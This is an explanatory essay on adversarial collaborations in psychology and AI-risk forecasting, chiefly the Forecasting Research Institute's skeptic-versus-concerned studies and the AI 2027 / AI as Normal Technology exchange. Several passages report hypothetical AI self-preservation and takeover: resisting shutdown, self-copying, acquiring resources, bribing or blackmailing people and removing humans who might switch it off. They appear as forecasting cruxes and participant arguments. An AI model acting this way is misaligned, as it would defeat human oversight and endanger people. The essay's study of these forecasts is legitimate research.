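Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. One camp believes they do, a second expects people to be about equally rigid whatever their politics, and a third expects the most rigidity at both extremes. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view.

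The participants first had to deal with the fact that nobody agreed on what rigidity is. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured it, and each participant rated every one separately. Many were unusable because at least one participant thought them flawed or biased. Some questionnaires on dogmatism, for instance, contain political content, so they partly measure ideology itself. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it.

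To find evidence that would be equally unwelcome to both sides, the team then tested pairs of statements on 2,012 people and kept the balanced pairs. The statements in one pair were that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the main studies, participants rated how accurate a statement was from 0 to 100, read evidence for it attributed to a university, and rated it again. The first study had 2,455 participants and the second had 3,726, with extra recruits from the far left and right. A moderator who had not published in support of any of the three views did all the analysis.

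Most people moved toward the evidence. Liberals raised their ratings by an average of 20.4 points in the first study and 14.7 in the second, and conservatives by 17.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme politics also tended to move slightly less, though in the first study this held for only one of three measures of extremity. Bowes and colleagues concluded that these effects were too small to justify broad claims about ideology and rigidity.

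An outsider who had read only one camp's papers would probably have expected a much larger difference. But the team chose not to decide in advance how large an effect would count as meaningful. Someone who believes conservatives are more rigid can therefore point out that the difference appeared twice, while someone who believes the left and right are equally rigid can point out that it was only two or three points. The finding also covers only one measure, so anyone who thinks the team discarded a good measure has no reason to change their mind.

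### Language models as assistants

Narrowing 44 measures to one took a lot of expert time. In a recent project, researchers gave some of the early work to language models. The dispute was about minority salience, people's tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether this tendency is stronger when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live.

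*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes using AI models to extract and organize each camp's claims, identify the central disagreements and draft experiments. Researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered studies, which varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities. This let the team separate the effect of being rare in the picture from the effect of being rare in daily life. Participants overestimated the minority share, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community.

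After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together, probably mostly because of the data. The study had no comparison group working without AI, and Mellers and colleagues say they did not test whether the models improved on an ordinary adversarial collaboration. They suggest that a model can make collaboration easier to start and can seem fairer than a human organizer because it belongs to neither camp. But the model may not actually be neutral, which would matter a great deal if the dispute were about AI.

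### How often participants change their minds

Kahneman thought that people almost never change their minds. He first encountered the problem about 40 years before his lecture, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he expected, and within minutes she would find a convincing reason why it fit her theory. When she finally designed a test of his theory and the result contradicted it, he also found a way to reconcile the two.

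He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become cleverer when they have a bad result to explain. In his view, people normally reason forward, from a theory to its consequences. Before an experiment, they struggle to think of a slight change to the theory that would predict an unwelcome result, so they concede that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can work backward from it and find such a change much more easily. They then sincerely believe that their only mistake was to think the experiment was a fair test.

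This is a problem for any method based on cruxes, because people identify their cruxes by predicting what would change their minds. If Kahneman is right, they will tend to get this wrong, even in good faith.

Kahneman was himself another example. In a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he relied on experiments in which subtle cues changed people's behavior, such as a study in which thinking about old age made people walk more slowly. When other researchers failed to reproduce many of these results, he publicly retracted the chapter. Yet he could not think of one important opinion he had changed as a result.

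The best available counts of changed views come from the University of Pennsylvania, where Tetlock and Clark have led an Adversarial Collaboration Project. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 scholars from 18 collaborations and asked the 29 who responded whether either side had changed its views. Ten (34%) said yes, seven (24%) said no and twelve (41%) gave a more complicated answer. Because the question covered both sides, some of the ten may have been reporting a change in their opponent's views.

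Nobody said that the results had favored the opponent, and five people complained that their opponent had not changed position enough. The two sides of a dispute cannot both have done better than the other, so either some of these scholars judged their own results generously or the winners were more willing to answer the survey. The survey also omitted abandoned projects, which probably makes its findings even more favorable.

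An arbiter who had worked on several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not yet called for it, since they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. Most participants rated the collaborative work as better than their other research, and none rated it as worse. Of the 29 participants, 27 would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

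Kahneman thought the method could work without changing the adversaries' minds. He argued that as theorists keep adding excuses, everyone else can see that a theory is in trouble, even if its author never does. The researchers behind the discredited experiments on subtle cues never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on such work. An outsider can therefore learn more from whether one side keeps having to explain away the results of tests it had accepted as fair than from whether the adversaries end up agreeing.

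### Whether outsiders should trust a joint result

By Goldman's formula for the weight of a second opinion, outsiders have good reason to trust a finding that opponents have signed. If a researcher's ally would endorse her result 90% of the time if it were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong, the ally's support multiplies the odds that she is right by only about 1.1. An opponent might endorse it 60% of the time if it were right and 10% if it were wrong, so the opponent's support would multiply the odds by 6.

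The advantage shrinks when the joint conclusion is vague. Opponents can easily agree that both theories have some merit, whatever the data show, so their agreement adds little credibility. It adds much more when they endorse a specific result that one of them would have preferred not to find, such as the missing surge at the front of the brain.

The survey by Isch and colleagues covered only participants, so it does not show whether readers actually respond this way. One participant felt that the work had earned more appreciation than usual, while another expected that it would "probably be ignored" by people who prefer easy experiments that support what they already think. The open letter against the Cogitate study shows that a joint design does not guarantee trust among specialists, although many signatories objected mainly to one of the theories and might have disliked any study that took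 it seriously.

### What carries over to AI risk

Kahneman and Hertwig could collect new data by handing out another questionnaire, and Killingsworth already had the data that he and Kahneman needed. The 2023 collaboration on AI risk had neither option, so it relied on forecasting questions about events before 2030.

Some parts of the method don't need a decisive experiment. Skeptics and concerned experts could take a question such as whether an AI system resists being shut down, and go through every proposed measure until they find one that nobody considers rigged, as Bowes and colleagues did with rigidity. They could run the test on current models, with an arbiter holding the data and the right to publish. This would at least prevent each camp from designing experiments that suit it, as Kahneman and Hertwig each did with their follow-ups.

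The results would then have the same problem as those of the Cogitate study. A researcher who expects superintelligent AI to seek power has a general theory about intelligence and goals, but an experiment on today's models would test only one guess about how early that behavior should appear. If the models comply with shutdown, she can say that they are not yet capable enough. If they resist, a skeptic can blame a quirk of training that engineers will fix. Either explanation might be correct, and either might come from the 15 extra IQ points that Kahneman joked people gain when they explain away unwelcome results.

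Asking for numbers in advance makes such excuses easier to spot. Someone who wrote that a result would raise her estimate from 5% to 15% has made a clearer commitment than someone who agreed that it would be "a fair test". She can still say that the result was not the kind she had in mind, but readers can check that claim against the written criteria.

The length of these projects is a further constraint. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted, needed six or seven years to write a joint paper on when to trust it. The Cogitate study took seven years from planning to publication. Its results still applied because human brains had not changed, but a study of AI models that took as long would describe systems that people had long since replaced. A seven-year collaboration that began today would report in late 2033, after every question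 about 2030 had been answered.

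## Skeptics and concerned experts in forecasting studies

The eight-week collaboration on AI risk in 2023 followed a larger study by the same organization, the Forecasting Research Institute. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other.

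### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters in an ordinary tournament soon learn how accurate they were. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that this feedback comes slowly for existential risk, and that near-term events are poor substitutes for the long-run outcome. The 2022 tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

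Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then worked in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from various fields. In the third stage the organizers combined the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the organizers asked them to explain their reasons. The explanations and discussions totaled more than five million words.

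The organizers spent about six months writing definitions so that people who gave different estimates for an AI catastrophe would be estimating the same event. The audience in Toronto had no such definition of "existential threat".

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups disagreed much less about the technology. Experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this disagreement about growth helps explain the disagreement about risk, because someone can expect very capable AI and still expect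 society to absorb it gradually.

In the tournament, both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and solar flares, at about 0.004%. This is evidence against the idea, which Karger had considered, that experts exaggerate every danger. Unlike AI, these natural dangers have a long historical record from which anyone can calculate a rate.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Rosenberg and colleagues collected several explanations from readers of the first results. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant,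 hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Damien Laird thought that engagement within the teams had declined as the tournament went on.

### How the 2023 study worked

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next study partly to test these explanations. It published a long report in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

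All 11 skeptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning. The organizers wanted the concerned side to be people who would put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names from Open Philanthropy staff, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

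Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and has staff working on reducing long-run risks to humanity, helped choose the participants on the side closer to its own concerns. Rosenberg and colleagues present its approval of these participants as a sign of quality, since critics of the tournament had complained that nobody there could make the case for AI risk well. They add that several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run forecasts. This fairly answers doubts about competence, but a different foundation might have recommended people with different reasons for concern, who might have proposed different cruxes.

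Before the discussions began, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how AI could transform the world, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned participants had no equivalent preparation in the skeptics' arguments.

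Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator who asked follow-up questions. The organizers moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the discussion took place in writing on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

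To find cruxes, participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the organizers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. Participants then spent about an hour on more careful versions of four questions. Three of the four were about events before 2030, and the fourth was about economic growth by 2070.

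The organizers had asked participants to work three to ten hours a week, or 24 to 80 hours in total. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the skeptics had more to read and also chose to work longer on their forecasts. They wonder whether the skeptics were more conscientious, since they also answered emails and met deadlines more reliably. The study therefore tested what happens when skeptics study the case for concern more thoroughly than it tested what happens when concerned participants study the case for skepticism.

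### Small changes and their causes

The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end.

The skeptics' forecasts moved less consistently than the medians suggest. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. Their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The lowest forecast in the group rose from one in a billion to one in a million, a thousandfold increase that barely changes its distance from 20%.

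Among the concerned participants, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six cited the public and political response to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and over the following weeks regulators and prominent researchers began to take the danger more seriously. One participant halved a forecast of 60% partly because of this. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

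The study had no comparison group that followed the news without talking to skeptics, so it can't show how much of the five-point drop the discussions caused. The participants' own explanations suggest the discussions caused well under half of it.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues organized their results around four hypotheses about why the camps disagree. The first combined the complaints about the 2022 tournament and held that the participants may not have been good enough, may have engaged too little, or may never have understood the other side.

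After the project, the organizers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two camps gave fairly similar answers. Both said skeptics think that killing everyone would be hard, that extinction would take many steps, and that the arguments for expecting it are mostly theoretical. Both said the concerned side worries about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

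A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed a gap in the skeptics' list of reasons for concern. The list covered most of the concerned participants' arguments but omitted the first one, that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which reverses the skeptics' own reasoning. The skeptics did include a point that the concerned group emphasized much less, that even an unlikely disaster calls for caution if it is bad enough.

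Skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and timing was one of the deepest differences between the camps. The organizers' list of what concerned participants saw as the best skeptical arguments similarly has no heading for timing, although two of those participants mentioned how slowly businesses adopt new technology.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a kind of understanding that goes beyond summarizing an argument and takes longer to reach. They also point to the camps' ratings of each other. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not.

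Karger, in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, replied that critics can always ask for more engagement. He said people had spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so there is no evidence against it either. The report calls the evidence against this first hypothesis "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion, and "moderate" fits the results better.

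*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it. In the 2023 study, though, the skeptics did the reading, and their forecasts hardly moved after a median of 80 hours of work. Eleven people selected for their skepticism can't settle the question, but their forecasts are evidence against the idea that anyone who hears the arguments will accept them.

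### The best crux and what each camp expected

The second hypothesis is that the camps disagree about 2100 because they expect different things by 2030. Karger was "saddest not to find strong evidence for" this hypothesis, since events would soon have shown who was right.

The most promising question was about METR, an organization that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It was called ARC Evals at the time. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things:

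- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire the resources they need
- avoid being shut down "in the wild", outside a controlled environment

The models would have to show these abilities in real conditions or in a close simulation. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The table compares these forecasts with those for some of the other questions. Before considering any of the questions, the median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

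| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
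| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |

These are medians for each column, so the numbers in a row may come from different people.

A positive finding by evaluators would multiply the median skeptic's forecast by ten. Skeptics in the study tended to distrust theoretical arguments for AI risk, but many said a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%, because its members disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Some would become more worried, since dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected. Others would be relieved that testing had caught the problem, and still others thought the two effects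 might cancel out.

If evaluators found nothing of the kind by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate to about 22.8%. Most of the expected agreement comes from this outcome, in which concerned participants lower their estimates slightly and skeptics keep theirs the same.

To measure the effect on disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, forming 121 pairs, and used the middle pair. For this question, that pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases).

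| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues use 22% as a compromise between Blake's and Yael's forecasts for the finding, and expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.5. This slightly overstates the change because they applied a 5.35% reduction in their logarithmic measure of disagreement to the plain gap. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. Either way, Blake and Yael can expect to remain more than 21 points apart after waiting seven years for the best question in the study to resolve.

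The same question was expected to remove more of the disagreement between some other pairs, including 23% on the logarithmic measure for a skeptic at 1.1% and a concerned participant at 30%. It was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next most common, whether an AI would write and release better AI software without being asked, was best for seven. For many pairs, however, the evaluators' finding would make no difference, and a few would end up further apart.

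The wording of the questions also caused problems. One skeptic pointed out that AI might have the three abilities in a very weak form. A concerned participant said their forecast depended heavily on what counted as resisting shutdown. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its results on LessWrong, one reader was confused about how several questions would resolve. Under the published criteria, each evaluating organization applies its own standard of what is effective, and a panel decides if their conclusions conflict. A "no" might also mean only that nobody had run a demanding enough test.

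### Questions that moved one camp or neither

Apart from the evaluators' finding, the two camps cared about different things. Four of the concerned group's five most informative questions were about alignment, and the fifth was about war between major powers. Karger suggested that such a war might lead governments to rush AI development. The skeptics looked for new lethal technologies and for signs that AI was seeking power, such as interference in an election. Many of them thought killing everyone would be too hard, so a technology that made it easier would matter to them.

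For each camp, the most informative question that could be settled before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would take notice if three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah halved their risk estimates. Of the nine skeptics who answered that question, seven said it would make no difference. One explained that the researchers seemed "to think very differently to me". Skeptics would instead take notice if superforecasters became worried.

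Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere conformity, because people who have changed their minds by 2030 have probably seen new evidence that would also persuade those who trust their reasoning. But a question about whether people will change their minds gives an outsider little help, because it doesn't identify the evidence. In the median pair for the question about alignment researchers, only the concerned participant would change their forecast, and the expected disagreement grew by about 10%.

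Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either camp. They included fast American economic growth, AI risk becoming a partisan issue, and AI writing academic reviews and popular apps on its own. Another was whether the US government would require testing. One camp put the chance at 80% and the other at 10%, but they agreed that the answer would tell them nothing about extinction. Two experts could debate required testing on stage for an hour without getting any closer to why they disagree about the risk.

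Some of the zeros probably reflect how the organizers wrote the questions. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down, an idea called instrumental convergence. Yet a question about four published demonstrations of it had no value for the median participant in either camp. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce. The threshold in the economic growth question was an average of 4% a year, which the United States had exceeded for several years in the late 1990s.

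### How far to trust the crux forecasts

No single near-term question explained more than about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that better questions may exist.

The forecasts may not be very reliable. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe rose to 37% if the disasters happened. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the disasters now lowered their estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Perhaps some people imagined a world that had acted on the warning, while others imagined one that was losing control.

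Some participants also misjudged their own reactions, as Kahneman would have expected. The concerned group often said that new policies would change their forecasts only a little. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the eight-week project because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI.

The small sample adds to the uncertainty, because the 121 pairs are all combinations of the same 22 people. Rosenberg and colleagues found that only a few questions remained near the top of the rankings once they allowed for chance. They also discarded 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because the probabilities contradicted each other.

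The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for informative questions using a method that does not require opponents to meet. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters separately. They arranged the events raised in the interviews into a tree, in which each later question assumes a particular answer to an earlier one. For example, the first question might be whether evaluators find dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030, and the next, assuming they do, whether governments manage to restrict those systems. This partly covers combinations of events, which the 2023 study left out.

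The interviews for *Conditional Trees* produced 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to compare those that would resolve by 2030 with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. On average, the new questions were about nine times as informative about AI extinction. Popular questions are a weak comparison, because people may like them for other reasons, and superforecasters' judgments do not show what would change concerned experts' minds. Still, asking people what would change their minds evidently works better than collecting questions that attract attention. The organizers of the 2023 study also considered cruxes from these interviews when choosing their own.

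### The next thousand years

The third hypothesis was that the camps expect different things in the long run. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers added a survey about what AI might do over the next thousand years. Both camps thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. "Powerful" meant better than humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

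Survey participants also estimated the probability of a bad outcome from AI, defined as human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Over the whole period, the concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%, but the groups differed much more about when such an outcome might happen.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
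|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger took this to mean that both groups are concerned about AI and disagree strongly about the timing. Rodriguez had often heard people say they weren't worried because society would handle AI safely. She now concluded that the skeptics mainly expected things to take longer to go wrong, which would justify many of the same precautions.

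But the two groups may have had rather different futures in mind when they gave 30% and 40%. For the period before 2100, the skeptics' medians for the three ways AI might cause extinction (deliberate action by AI, an accident, or human misuse) add up to about 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% for all the bad outcomes. The concerned group's add up to 15.5%, nearly half of their 35%. Medians don't add up exactly, but the difference is too large for that to matter. Skeptics were mostly thinking of disasters that people would survive. They even gave a higher chance than the concerned group that misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being this century (4% compared with 2%).

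Differing views on whether anyone would survive an AI catastrophe explain only part of the disagreement. The median concerned expert gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median skeptic gave 1%.

The concerned experts' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three skeptics answered "never". Since the skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100, Rosenberg and colleagues asked some of them why displacement would take another 350 years. They compared AI to self-driving cars, which handled most situations long before they could handle all of them. They said an AI that thinks well might still be clumsy in the physical world or run short of useful training data. The skeptics also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not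 use it widely, either because it cost too much or because they had decided against it. The concerned experts' median for this was 4%.

The concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that it could act in the world through computers or by bribing and blackmailing people. They also thought that most goals an advanced AI might have would give it a reason to remove humans, who compete for resources and might try to switch it off. Skeptics agreed that such goals were possible but saw no strong reason to think they were likely. One skeptic compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens without hunting down every one on Earth. A concerned participant instead compared humans to other mammals, which have had little influence over how humans reshaped the planet.

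The participants' views on economic growth show why forecasts of technology alone can't settle the argument. The concerned participants' median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the skeptics' was 2%. The skeptics' highest forecast, 11.2%, was below the concerned participants' lowest, 15%. But even if everyone agreed that such growth was coming, they would still disagree about the danger. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference, with both camps divided. Those who thought it would make catastrophe less likely argued that people must have learned to control AI if they could use it so productively.

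### Different standards of evidence

The fourth hypothesis was that the camps disagree about something deeper than AI. Rosenberg and colleagues observed that both agreed extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years would end, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

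The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted elaborate predictions. One said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Concerned participants thought comparisons with the past were a poor guide to something so new, and were more willing to follow an argument through several steps without direct evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the report may frustrate readers from either camp. Concerned readers will look for refutations of particular arguments and find skeptics repeating that the long-term future is hard to predict. Skeptical readers will look for a detailed account of how the disaster happens and often not find one.

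This hypothesis is plausible but the least tested of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues based it on comments and discussions about AI, and never asked participants to apply the same reasoning to an unrelated subject. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned participants might trust long theoretical arguments in general or only when the subject is AI. Trusting them in general would be a different way of thinking, which may be right or wrong, while trusting them only about AI may mean making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

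Another commenter offered a more charitable explanation. AI has never caused an extinction, so a skeptic can simply point to history, but anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. The concerned camp may use long arguments because its conclusion requires them, regardless of what its members normally prefer.

The first commenter accepted this and thought it weakened the concerned side's case. He argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to move people with excellent forecasting records even to 1% or 2%. He added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

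The skeptics' forecasting records deserve less weight here than they have been given. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one large project comparing superforecasters with other forecasters, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Nobody has shown that skill on such questions carries over to forecasts about 2100, and the researchers say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change that far ahead. They want to learn whether the two camps also differ over theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts.

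## Workshops and joint statements by opposed forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the 22 participants in its study because they disagreed. In 2025, two groups of forecasters whom many readers already saw as opposites began comparing their views without a study bringing them together. Some attended the same closed workshop, several debated each other in public, and five signed a joint essay in November.

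### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and coauthors including Scott Alexander, is a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake humanity. In the story, AI takes over the coding at leading AI companies, which speeds up their research until AI can do all of the research too. Superintelligence follows before the end of 2027. Ordinary life changes little until 2028, when AI starts to run factories and rebuild the economy.

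Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University took the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over decades. They divide the process into four steps: researchers develop a new capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws adapt, which is the slowest step. They therefore expect AI to affect society gradually even if the technology keeps improving quickly.

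### The workshop on automated AI research

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. Larsen and Kapoor both attended, along with people from AI companies, government and other research groups. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants easily talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed. They describe four:

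- explosion: AI does a growing share of the research and each advance speeds up the next, so the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold
- fizzle: AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to keep the gains compounding, and progress levels off early
- Amdahl's law: AI speeds up some kinds of work, such as coding, while other kinds still need people and hold back the whole process
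- expanding pie: each time AI takes over one kind of work, further progress turns out to need a new kind that only people can do

Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If coding and running experiments take 80% of a project's time and AI does them ten times faster, the project goes 3.6 times faster. Even if AI does them instantly, the project goes only five times faster, because the other 20% still takes people as long as before. Someone who expects an explosion thinks AI will soon take over that 20% as well, while someone who favors the expanding pie thinks new human work will keep appearing.

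The workshop participants also disagreed about what automated AI research would mean outside the AI field. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do such research would succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data in each field. According to Toner and colleagues, the answer depends largely on how little data an AI needs to learn a new task and whether simulations can replace slow real-world experiments, both of which researchers can start measuring now.

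Despite these differences, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should start preparing for one. The workshop was private, and readers can't tell from the report who held which view. Larsen is one of the report's 14 authors. Toner and colleagues thank Kapoor, who is not an author, for his part in the discussion, and they adapted two of their diagrams from one of his posts.

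### Why new data may settle little

Toner and colleagues expect evidence to do little to settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain why a setback for its view is temporary. In 2025, for example, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress may see this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the models to the computer and predict that the models will catch up once engineers improve it.

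Opposed forecasters can also interpret evidence of rapid progress differently. If AI automates more and more research tasks, one camp expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The other can answer that the automated tasks were the easy ones, which people could describe and grade precisely, and that AI will soon run out of them.

Kahneman noticed that researchers get cleverer at defending a theory after a result goes against it. Both camps of AI risk forecasters have their explanations ready before the result arrives. These explanations may be reasonable, but they mean that few near-term events would be very informative to either side.

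The report still recommends collecting better data. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of a research program. How quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next might show how soon it will reach the top. However, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and there may be little evidence about those rungs until shortly before full automation. AI companies also hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish.

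Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, spent the workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. In a footnote to their later joint essay, they wrote that they were "all quite surprised when the effort failed". They disagreed wildly about the long run, but their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped. Similarly, in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, no question about events before 2030 accounted for much of the gap between skeptics and concerned experts.

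### The joint essay

Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft of a joint statement, based on his conversations with them at CSET and elsewhere. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor then rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. *Asterisk* magazine published it on its blog on November 12, 2025, as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

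Carlini's role resembled that of the arbiter in the 2001 protocol for adversarial collaboration, who may write the sections that both sides accept. But Carlini had no experiment to run and no predictions to hold the others to.

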